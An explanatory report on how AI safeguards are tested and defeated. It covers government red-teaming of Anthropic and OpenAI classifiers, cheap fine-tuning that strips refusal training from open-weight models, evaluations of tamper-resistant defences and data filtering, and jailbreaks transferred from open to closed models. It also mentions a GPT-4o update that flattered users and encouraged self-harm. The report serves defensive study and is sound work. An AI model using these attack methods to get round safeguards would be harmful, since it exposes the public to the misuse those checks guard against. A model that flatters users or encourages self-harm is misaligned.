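Anthropic says documentation let the testers focus on promising areas instead of "searching blindly", and live scores helped them refine their attacks. The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking that one technique. The testers also built software that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published the post.

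OpenAI says the access made testing more efficient and exposed some failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach. In response to the reports, it fixed parts of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. It also used a set of the Institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring.

OpenAI reports a much faster repair in a separate project with CAISI. The US team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. It combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but they were mostly conventional software faults, so the quick repair is little evidence of how long it takes to fix a universal jailbreak.

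### How much the information itself helped

The companies' accounts don't isolate the effect of inside information. Neither describes a second team with the same skills and time but no privileged access, and neither estimates how many hours the information saved. The testers included specialists in attacking AI systems and, at the UK Institute, in biosecurity. They could also consult the engineers who built the safeguards about problems. A team like that might have found many of the same weaknesses with an ordinary user account.

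The companies also have an interest in presenting the programmes as a success. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped the institute's tests, but gives no figures. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* covers both programmes from outside but relies largely on the companies' posts for what the testers found.

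Still, some of the information probably helped, especially the live classifier scores. Suppose a classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.5, and someone's first attempt scores 0.95 and their second 0.6. An ordinary user would see two identical refusals, but a tester who can see the scores would know that the second attempt came much closer to getting through.

A real attacker would find some of these advantages easier to get than others. Someone could leak a description of the safeguards or a list of known weaknesses in a single document, but getting live scores requires continuing access to the provider's systems or a copy of the classifier. A leak also wouldn't protect an attacker from account bans, which the UK testers didn't have to worry about. OpenAI reports the Institute's view that, by the end of the project, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would trigger many warnings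 and probably lose their account. Leaked documents might still reduce the number of attempts an attacker needed.

Leaked information also goes out of date. Parts of a leaked description of Anthropic's early classifiers would have become useless after the redesign. A list of weaknesses is valuable only until the provider fixes them, so the lack of published repair times is an important gap in the evidence.

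### What auditors need

In 2024, when most outside testers had only black-box access to closed models, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued for giving them more. Testers with black-box access can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, so they may not know which safeguard stopped an attack. They can also try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With documentation and the results of internal tests, they can look for problems the developer hasn't examined.

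The government programmes followed much of this advice. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so that the UK testers could study others separately, and Anthropic shared the weaknesses it already knew about. The results fit the paper's argument that better access leads to better testing, but they don't prove it, for the same reason that they don't measure how much a leak would help an attacker.

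The paper goes further and recommends access to a model's weights and internal activity. Neither company's post mentions giving government testers the weights. Much of the evidence for this recommendation comes from image classifiers, where attackers who can see inside the model have a large advantage. The paper acknowledges that techniques using this inside information are harder to apply to language models, and that some methods requiring only ordinary access are competitive with them.

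### The argument over secrecy

If a company keeps its safeguards secret, attackers have to work out how the safeguards work. That takes time and more requests, which gives the company more chances to notice them. If the company published its thresholds, content rules and unfixed weaknesses, every attacker could start with some of the advantages the government testers had.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. An army can easily replace a stolen key, but replacing the whole system is slow and expensive. AI safeguards have no exact equivalent of a key, but a provider can change a threshold or train a new classifier after a leak, as Anthropic did within weeks when Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. A flaw in the overall design is harder to fix, and until the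 provider does so, a safeguard that depended on secrecy may offer little protection.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. In a forum thread called *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, an OpenAI customer described running training data through the company's public moderation tool, which approved almost all of it. OpenAI then rejected the file as unsafe, and the customer couldn't tell whether the real check was stricter or used a hidden limit. With an exact public copy of the check, the customer could have found out, but attackers could also have tested their files without submitting them for training.

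Companies can share details with selected testers without publishing them. The 2024 audit paper suggests letting auditors run their tests on the developer's servers, inviting them to supervised sites, and having them sign confidentiality contracts like those used in financial auditing. It argues that these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to the level of common existing practices, and that employees may be a greater risk because competitors regularly try to recruit them. The paper bases these claims on comparisons with other industries and doesn't measure how often AI auditors leak information.

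Anthropic has published the general design of its classifiers and how it trains them, but gives live scores and documented weaknesses only to trusted testers. Tests that use this inside information can show a company how its safeguards would perform after a leak. Outsiders learn much less from them, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how long its safeguards withstood attacks by the government teams.

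## What happens to safeguards when the weights are public?

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without classifiers, retrain it to stop refusing, and use it where the developer can't see. Attackers mostly no longer need to study the safeguards, because removing them is easier.

### What becomes of each safeguard

Account checks and bans stop working, because someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need an account. The developer can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but can't cut off someone who ignores it.

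When a model's weights are public, anyone who runs the model can leave out its classifiers and probes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think developers can still usefully publish classifiers alongside a model. Honest businesses can then build them into their own products. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers may add its own filters and account checks, but an attacker can avoid them by running the model privately.

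A downloaded model includes its refusal training, but someone with the weights can remove it. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone the best current refusal training. The same is true of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering the original training data may be harder to undo, since it leaves less knowledge to recover.

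Monitoring also ends, because private use leaves no records with the developer. As a result, it may never learn about a weakness that attackers exploit in private.

Even when the developer learns of a flaw, it can't repair the copies that people already have. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

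Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but motivated attackers can still find copies stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers have good reason to keep the old one, and businesses with products built on it keep its flaws until they update.

Some developers may therefore want to open a model in stages, perhaps offering it first to a small group or through an API and watching for misuse before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who offers fine-tuning at this stage would usually choose not to screen the training data, because it wants to see what people will do with the model once nothing stops them.

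An attacker can still jailbreak a downloaded model, and for a single question that may be easier than retraining it. When the UK AI Security Institute timed its experts' attempts to defeat different systems' safeguards, they succeeded very quickly on open-weight models and about as quickly on closed models with weak defences, but took far longer on well-defended closed models. The protection lost by releasing a model's weights therefore depends on how well the developer would have guarded the model if it had stayed closed. Releasing a model with defences as weak as Grok 4.5's would lose much less protection than releasing Fable 5.

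### How cheaply refusal training comes off

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several earlier results on what it takes to undo a model's safety training. One research group did it to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Another needed only about 100 training examples. These experiments used models that are now several generations old.

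Many attackers don't need to remove safeguards themselves, because they can download a modified model that someone else has shared. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This makes it less reassuring that, as Bengio and colleagues report, many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards themselves. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

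Larger models are harder to alter because they need more hardware. FAR.AI's software for removing safeguards could handle models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on a machine with eight high-end Nvidia chips. FAR.AI had to write separate code and use a compressed version for the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters.

They wrote this software to measure what a model can do once its safeguards are gone. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested five Llama-3 models from Meta and five Qwen-2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked each model harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and recorded how often it complied. They also gave it a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. They then combined the two results:

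effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of harmful requests answered

The safety gap is the difference between a model's score with its safeguards and its score without them. The original Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful biology requests, although one of the five complied much more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed the models' knowledge of biology, so the refusal training had mostly hidden what they knew. The smallest model answered about 55% of the knowledge questions correctly, and the largest about 85%.

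The safety gap grew with model size in both families. A model that answers 85% of the knowledge questions correctly scores 0.04 if it complies with 5% of harmful requests and 0.81 if it complies with 95%. A model that answers 55% correctly and complies with 95% of harmful requests scores 0.52. Tests of the original models did not reveal this growth because their scores stayed roughly level as size increased.

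The scores are only a rough guide to danger. The knowledge test offers four choices, so a model that guessed every answer and complied with 95% of requests would still score about 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do worse on a dangerous request than on harmless questions about the same subject, in which case the formula overstates the risk. The models they tested had ordinary refusal training, so the results don't apply to models trained specifically to resist tampering.

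Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards usually lowered the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions, by 10 to 30 percentage points, but larger models lost less. A second removal technique, which involves no training, caused almost no loss. Defenders therefore can't count on lost quality to make a model useless once its safeguards are gone.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

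Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to the knowledge already in the model. A well-funded attacker might also train the model to be better at causing harm. OpenAI tested both possibilities before it released gpt-oss, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist training data, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants, to make gpt-oss-120b comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 security puzzles from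 hacking competitions.

They compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 and also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, collaborated on more biology tests.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
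|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | About equal to all three |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
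| SecureBio tests, on average | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Cybersecurity | No better | Not compared |

Examining only the version a developer releases isn't enough. On the test with written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, but after the hostile training it scored above the human experts' baseline.

In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The original model hadn't refused any of the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make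 that many attempts, but the number would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these results affected the release decision in two ways. First, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model didn't reach OpenAI's High level, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Second, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had for earlier models, because the company would have few ways to intervene after release.

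The second conclusion is fairly robust. The researchers gave the hostile training only to gpt-oss. The other open-weight models might have done better with it too, and gpt-oss would then have added even less. The first conclusion is less certain. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might get more out of the model, including larger training datasets, better tools and further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The threshold was also close, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, released a month earlier, as High in biology.

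A test before release also can't include methods that people invent later. Attackers can apply new training data and software to the same weights for years. Casper and colleagues note that longer reasoning and fine-tuning on a few examples have already raised some models' abilities well above what their developers advertised.

Comparing each release with existing models has its own weakness. If every new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each would pass the comparison, yet after ten releases attackers could have a far more dangerous model than they started with. Both Wallace and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues warn about this, and the OpenAI researchers recommend also judging a model's absolute danger.

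### Whether other developers run such tests

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Most technical reports for such models didn't cover tampering. Their examples are mainly models from 2025, so the finding doesn't show what developers have done since.

Dombrowski and colleagues looked at three developers in mid-2025. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba reported low compliance with harmful requests for Qwen-2.5, apparently measured with the safeguards in place. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models.

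Meta has since released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for people to run on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the release date as 10 August 2026 and the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to modify the model. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under the heading of preparedness. The value of such assessments for an open-weight model depends on whether the testers also retrained the model for harmful use, which a list of risk areas doesn't show.

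Developers who want to run these tests have no settled method to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, but that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Results can change with small differences in training settings, and researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as training steps, computing power or money. Without a common method, a developer could run a weak attack on its own model and report that the safeguards had survived.

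### Fine-tuning through a provider

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent all of these attacks, because attackers can still fine-tune some closed models through an API. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that fine-tuning is the underlying weakness and that it affects any model whose provider sells fine-tuning access. The researchers who removed safeguards through OpenAI's API for $0.20 also removed them from an open-weight Llama model, which supports this argument.

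The cost of removing safeguards doesn't distinguish public weights from API access. An attack through an API cost $0.20, while the spending limit for the attack on Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights are public, was $200. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes removal as far cheaper with public weights, which these figures don't support. They don't prove that removal is cheaper through an API either, because the models and methods differed.

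A larger difference is that the provider keeps some control over the model. It chooses which models to offer and can screen the training data, test the altered model and keep its classifiers running. These checks miss some attacks, but the provider can still delete the altered copy, close the account or end the service for everyone. A developer has none of these powers over someone who has downloaded the weights. Gomes shows that a fine-tuning API can be dangerous, but not that it is as dangerous as a public release.

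Gomes also argues that restrictions may move risky activity instead of stopping it. People who can't get an open-weight model legally might turn to foreign providers or informal channels, where nobody monitors them. The evidence comes from related cases. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show people evading restrictions, but they don't measure what attackers would do if a particular model stayed closed.

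Gomes would instead build controls into computer chips, for example by having them keep verifiable records of training runs. In principle, this could apply to people who fine-tune downloaded weights. It would do little about chips already in use, as Gomes acknowledges.

### What outside researchers gain

Dombrowski and colleagues could measure the safety gap without asking Meta or Alibaba for permission. Outsiders can't do the same with a closed model unless the provider arranges it, and then the provider decides who takes part and what they see. Public weights also let researchers examine a model's internal activity, which the 2024 audit paper recommends for serious testing. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek R1 as an example, since it allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most capable of its time.

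Companies with closed models frequently adopt techniques and safety practices that others developed on open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an interim update to Bengio and colleagues' survey.

Public weights make it more likely that someone finds a harmful flaw, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed. Finding a flaw also does less good than it would in a closed model, because the developer can fix later versions but not the copies attackers already have.

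Open weights also have benefits beyond research. Businesses and public bodies can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language or to medical notes, and run it on their own machines without sending private data to another company. Gomes considers such models one of the few practical routes to advanced AI for countries that lack the computing power to train their own.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. More capable models are harder to judge because they are more useful to both safety researchers and attackers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying each release to concrete safety criteria that testers can check, and delaying any model that doesn't meet them.

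## Can safeguards in open-weight models be made to resist removal?

Developers can make a safeguard harder to remove by leaving dangerous knowledge in the model but making it hard to reach, or by trying to stop the model from learning it at all. Keeping the knowledge out has worked much better so far, but the tests have mostly used small models and questions about biology or medicine. An attacker who has the resources for enough training can still defeat either approach.

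An attacker who alters a model needs it to give harmful answers without losing the ability that makes those answers useful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, therefore define a successful attack by two conditions:

*F* > *f* and *U* > *u*

*F* is the altered model's performance on the forbidden subject, and *f* is the most the developer will accept. *U* is its performance on everything else, and *u* is the least that would make the model worth using. A defence works if no attack within the attacker's means can raise *F* above *f* while keeping *U* at or above *u*. The defence must also leave the released model nearly as good at ordinary work as it was before.

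### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo because developers train the model to behave well as released, not after someone has altered it. Tamper-resistant training adds simulated attacks to the training process. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

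TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. The researchers copy the model, fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, and measure how much of the dangerous knowledge or behaviour comes back. They then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, and repeat the process with other attacks. In simplified notation, they look for the weights *θ* that minimise:

*a* × (average of *R*(*A*(*θ*)) over the simulated attacks *A*) + *b* × *D*(*θ*)

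Here *A*(*θ*) is the model after attack *A*, *R* measures how much the attack recovered, and *D* measures the damage to the model's ordinary ability. *a* and *b* set the balance between the two goals. Without *D*, the researchers could make the model very resistant by overwriting its weights with random noise, but it would be useless.

The researchers calculate a correction on the attacked copy and apply it to the original, because tracing how every original weight affects the outcome of a whole attack would take too much computing. The choice of *R* matters. An earlier method made the attacker's errors as large as possible, but the model learned to produce huge errors only at the start of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, TAR makes the model as uncertain as possible about the subject, and this worked throughout the simulated attack.

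Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues weakened their claims for TAR between versions of their paper. In the August 2024 abstract, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, where a step is one update of the weights from a small batch of examples. They reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the final version (2025), they claimed resistance to only hundreds of steps and gave 500 as an example of a reasonable limit for the attacker. They also stopped calling tamper resistance a "tractable problem" and wrote that progress on it was possible.

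The final version still reports a large effect. The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, and attacked it in up to 26 ways. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on material that is harmless but closely related to that knowledge. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge after attack, no defence | After attack, four older methods | After attack, TAR | Ordinary knowledge, no defence | Ordinary knowledge, TAR |
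|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% to 66.0% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% to 47.5% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% to 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

In these tests, TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge inaccessible, while the older methods barely helped. But it also lowered the model's scores on ordinary knowledge by 7 to 13 percentage points, which is a lot for a developer whose model has to compete with others.

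### Tests by other researchers

Researchers who invent a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead ran the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences. For each model and attack, they searched for the settings that did the most harm while lowering the model's score on a broad knowledge test by no more than 10%. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for a harmful request.

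Every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74. TAR did best among the five defended versions, with a highest score under attack of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of that gap arose because the TAR model did not answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

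Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences made almost no difference on two of the models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from around 40% to below 10%, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

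Some of these defences work against weaker attacks. When the attacker could train for at most 64 steps and only 2% of the training data was harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster might therefore help a company that sells fine-tuning and worries about customers hiding a few harmful examples in a large file, but it gives little protection against someone who has the weights and can choose all of the training data.

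*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these failures. It surveys 15 defences and finds that each assumes a limited attacker, for example one who changes the weights only slightly or stops after a short training run. Nothing enforces those limits once the weights are released. The paper also cites earlier work in which ordinary variations in the attacker's training set-up overturned the original conclusions about TAR.

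To test their explanation, they applied six defences to four models and ran a single 3,375-step attack on each combination at three training speeds, for 72 runs in all. Every defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest speed, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

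Some of the six were self-destructing defences, which let harmful training proceed but are supposed to ruin the model's ordinary ability in the process. One of them, CTRAP, largely failed to do so on the model Zephyr-7B. Harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while ordinary ability fell only from 57% to 50%.

One defence, VAA, which trains a model to keep refusing when its weights shift slightly, did hold on one model. It kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.07 throughout the attack, but the protected model started with an ability score of 43%, compared with 66% for the undefended model. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.36 despite VAA, though the model's ability fell from 46% to 26% by the end, so the attacker would have been left with a weak model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, and VAA might also fail under a longer attack.

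A test that looks only at the end of an attack can miss how long a defence lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, give the example of one model that stays safe for 400 steps and another that fails at step 50. Both may end up in the same state, but the first costs the attacker much more. They therefore tested 11 models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps and calculated:

score = average over the attack of *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*)

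*S*(*t*) is the share of dangerous-knowledge questions the model gets wrong at step *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the share of ordinary questions it gets right. Multiplying them keeps a model from scoring well by being safe but useless.

Among three defended versions of Llama 3 8B, the one with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training, scored 0.321. Another, which scrambles the processing of harmful text, scored 0.297. The undefended comparison model, the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, so the best defence's small lead may be due to chance.

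TAR came last of the 11 models, at 0.145. Averaged over the attack, its model got about 92% of the dangerous questions wrong. Random guessing among four options would get only 75% wrong, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which would also explain its ordinary score of about 14%.

Microsoft's small Phi-3 model had the highest score, 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully prepared synthetic training data might explain the result. A model also scores higher if it knows little about dangerous biology in the first place, whatever the reason.

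Attackers may not need to fine-tune a model to bypass its safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested three open-weight models against attacks that involve no training and take fewer resources. One model had safety training built into its pretraining, and another had a self-destructing safeguard. Harmful answers still rose substantially. A defence that only makes fine-tuning harder does not stop these attacks. The paper recommends testing models against them, as well as against fine-tuning, before release.

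### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences try to control what a model does with knowledge it already has. If the developer instead filters a dangerous subject out of the data used in pretraining, the stage when a model learns most of what it knows, an attacker has to teach the model that subject rather than recover suppressed knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used an AI model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. A simple program searched the training data for these terms and passed about 92% of the documents without further checks. Documents with two or more of the terms went to a classifier, which checked whether the text was really about the unwanted subject. This second check used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the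 model.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. This also removed a good deal of harmless science, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model originally. The experiment shows that filtering withstands an attack that uses little compute, but doesn't show that it would survive an attacker who used even 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

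The filtered models could still use the missing material when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a web search tool might. Adding a safeguard that scrambles how the model processes harmful text helped prevent this, but no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. A novice working alone may not know which material to look for or whether to trust it, but this is less of an obstacle when the model can search for itself.

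How well filtering works also depends on what it is meant to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it can limit a model's knowledge of a whole field of science or engineering. It does much less for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. It may also be hard to use against hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Even in biology, how the filtering is done matters, since OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss appears to have had little effect.

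Developers may also discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run, and correcting it could mean retraining the model from scratch, as Casper and colleagues point out. Mistakes are more likely when the training data includes web text in many languages. Researchers also haven't yet established which training texts produce which abilities. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

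*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes hiding individual words or passages instead of deleting whole documents, because unwanted material often appears in documents that are otherwise harmless. This could preserve more of the harmless text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the same work found filtering reduced knowledge of the target subject more in larger models. The largest model in the comparison had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading open-weight models, so the finding may not apply to them.

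Some developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. According to the protein study, nobody had previously tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models.

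### Making later learning harder

A model trained on filtered text can still learn the missing subject after release. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to slow this learning by using some of the removed documents during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about one billion parameters.

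To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model trained without a filter. The table gives the results for their largest model. Loss measures prediction error, so a positive number means the model did worse than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Change in loss on general text | Change in loss on biology questions |
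|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering words within documents | 0.23 million tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering whole documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | +0.01 | +0.59 |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times longer than with filtering alone, and there was little damage outside medicine and biology. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model. But the attack still used only two million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text used to train the model. On medical exam questions, the model's lead over word-level filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

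These figures are lower than the 300 million tokens of training that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical writing well, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether theirs could answer questions about the filtered subject. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. The larger figure is therefore a better guide to how much training an attacker would need to get useful answers, although the models and subjects also differed.

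Both of these methods require a developer to train the model from scratch. Li and colleagues propose a method called preemptive unlearning, which a developer could apply to a finished model. They briefly train a throwaway copy of the model on sample material from the forbidden subject and note which of its internal units become more active. They then push those units in the original model into a range where they barely respond to further training. They also train the model not to give forbidden answers and to keep its ordinary skills.

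Li and colleagues compared the new method with eight existing ones, all adjusted to keep at least 95% of the model's ordinary ability. After 125 steps of hostile fine-tuning, the protected model answered 34.1% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the undefended one. But an older unlearning method called RMU did almost as well, at 34.8%. In the TAR experiments, a different model protected with RMU had returned to 64.9%. Li and colleagues may therefore have used a much milder attack, and their result is weak evidence of how the new method would perform against a strong one.

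Another experiment tested whether the method could stop a model from learning facts about invented authors. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest Qwen model tested, an attacker could extract about 91% of the facts from the undefended model midway through the attack. With the defence, this fell to 45% when the developer and the attacker used the same examples. When they used different examples about the same authors, it was 93%, so the defence gave no benefit. A developer can't know which examples an attacker will choose, so the result with different examples is more realistic. The method did help some smaller models when the examples differed.

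### The price an attacker would pay elsewhere

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a realistic aim is to make removal take too much effort to be worthwhile. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a defence does not need to stop an attacker who could pay a large part of the cost of pretraining, because that attacker could train a model without safeguards instead.

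Most attackers have much cheaper alternatives than training their own model. A more useful test for a single release is whether:

cost of removing the safeguard + cost of any ability lost > cost of getting the same help elsewhere

Attackers might get the help they want from another open-weight model or from a closed model with weak defences, such as Grok 4.5. If that takes less effort than removing a new open-weight model's safeguards, the new model doesn't make the help easier to get, even though its safeguards can be removed. Strengthening them further would achieve little until the alternatives also became harder to use.

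By this standard, a fairly modest defence could be enough for a model that is no better than its rivals. A model with a dangerous ability that no other available model has would need a far stronger defence, because the attacker's next-best option might be to train a model or hire an expert. No defence tested so far has been shown to be that strong. Researchers also mostly measure resistance in training steps or tokens, which developers would have to convert into money and expertise to compare it with an attacker's other options.

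## Do open weights help attackers against closed models?

Open weights can help an attacker against closed models in two ways. The attacker can develop attacks on an open-weight model in private and then try them on a closed one. They can also split a harmful task, sending the difficult but harmless-looking parts to a strong closed model and the rest to an open-weight model without safeguards. Experiments show a clear gain from splitting tasks. Attacks developed on open-weight models have worked on closed ones since 2023, but the evidence that they work on the best-protected systems of 2026 is much weaker.

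### Practising in private

An attacker can make as many attempts on a downloaded model as their hardware allows, and the closed model's provider sees none of them. The attacker can then send the closed model only the attempts that worked on the downloaded one.

Researchers showed in 2023 that jailbreaks developed on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, could also work on larger closed models. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), over 45% of them worked on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and over 85% worked on GPT-3.5. Those models are now several generations old.

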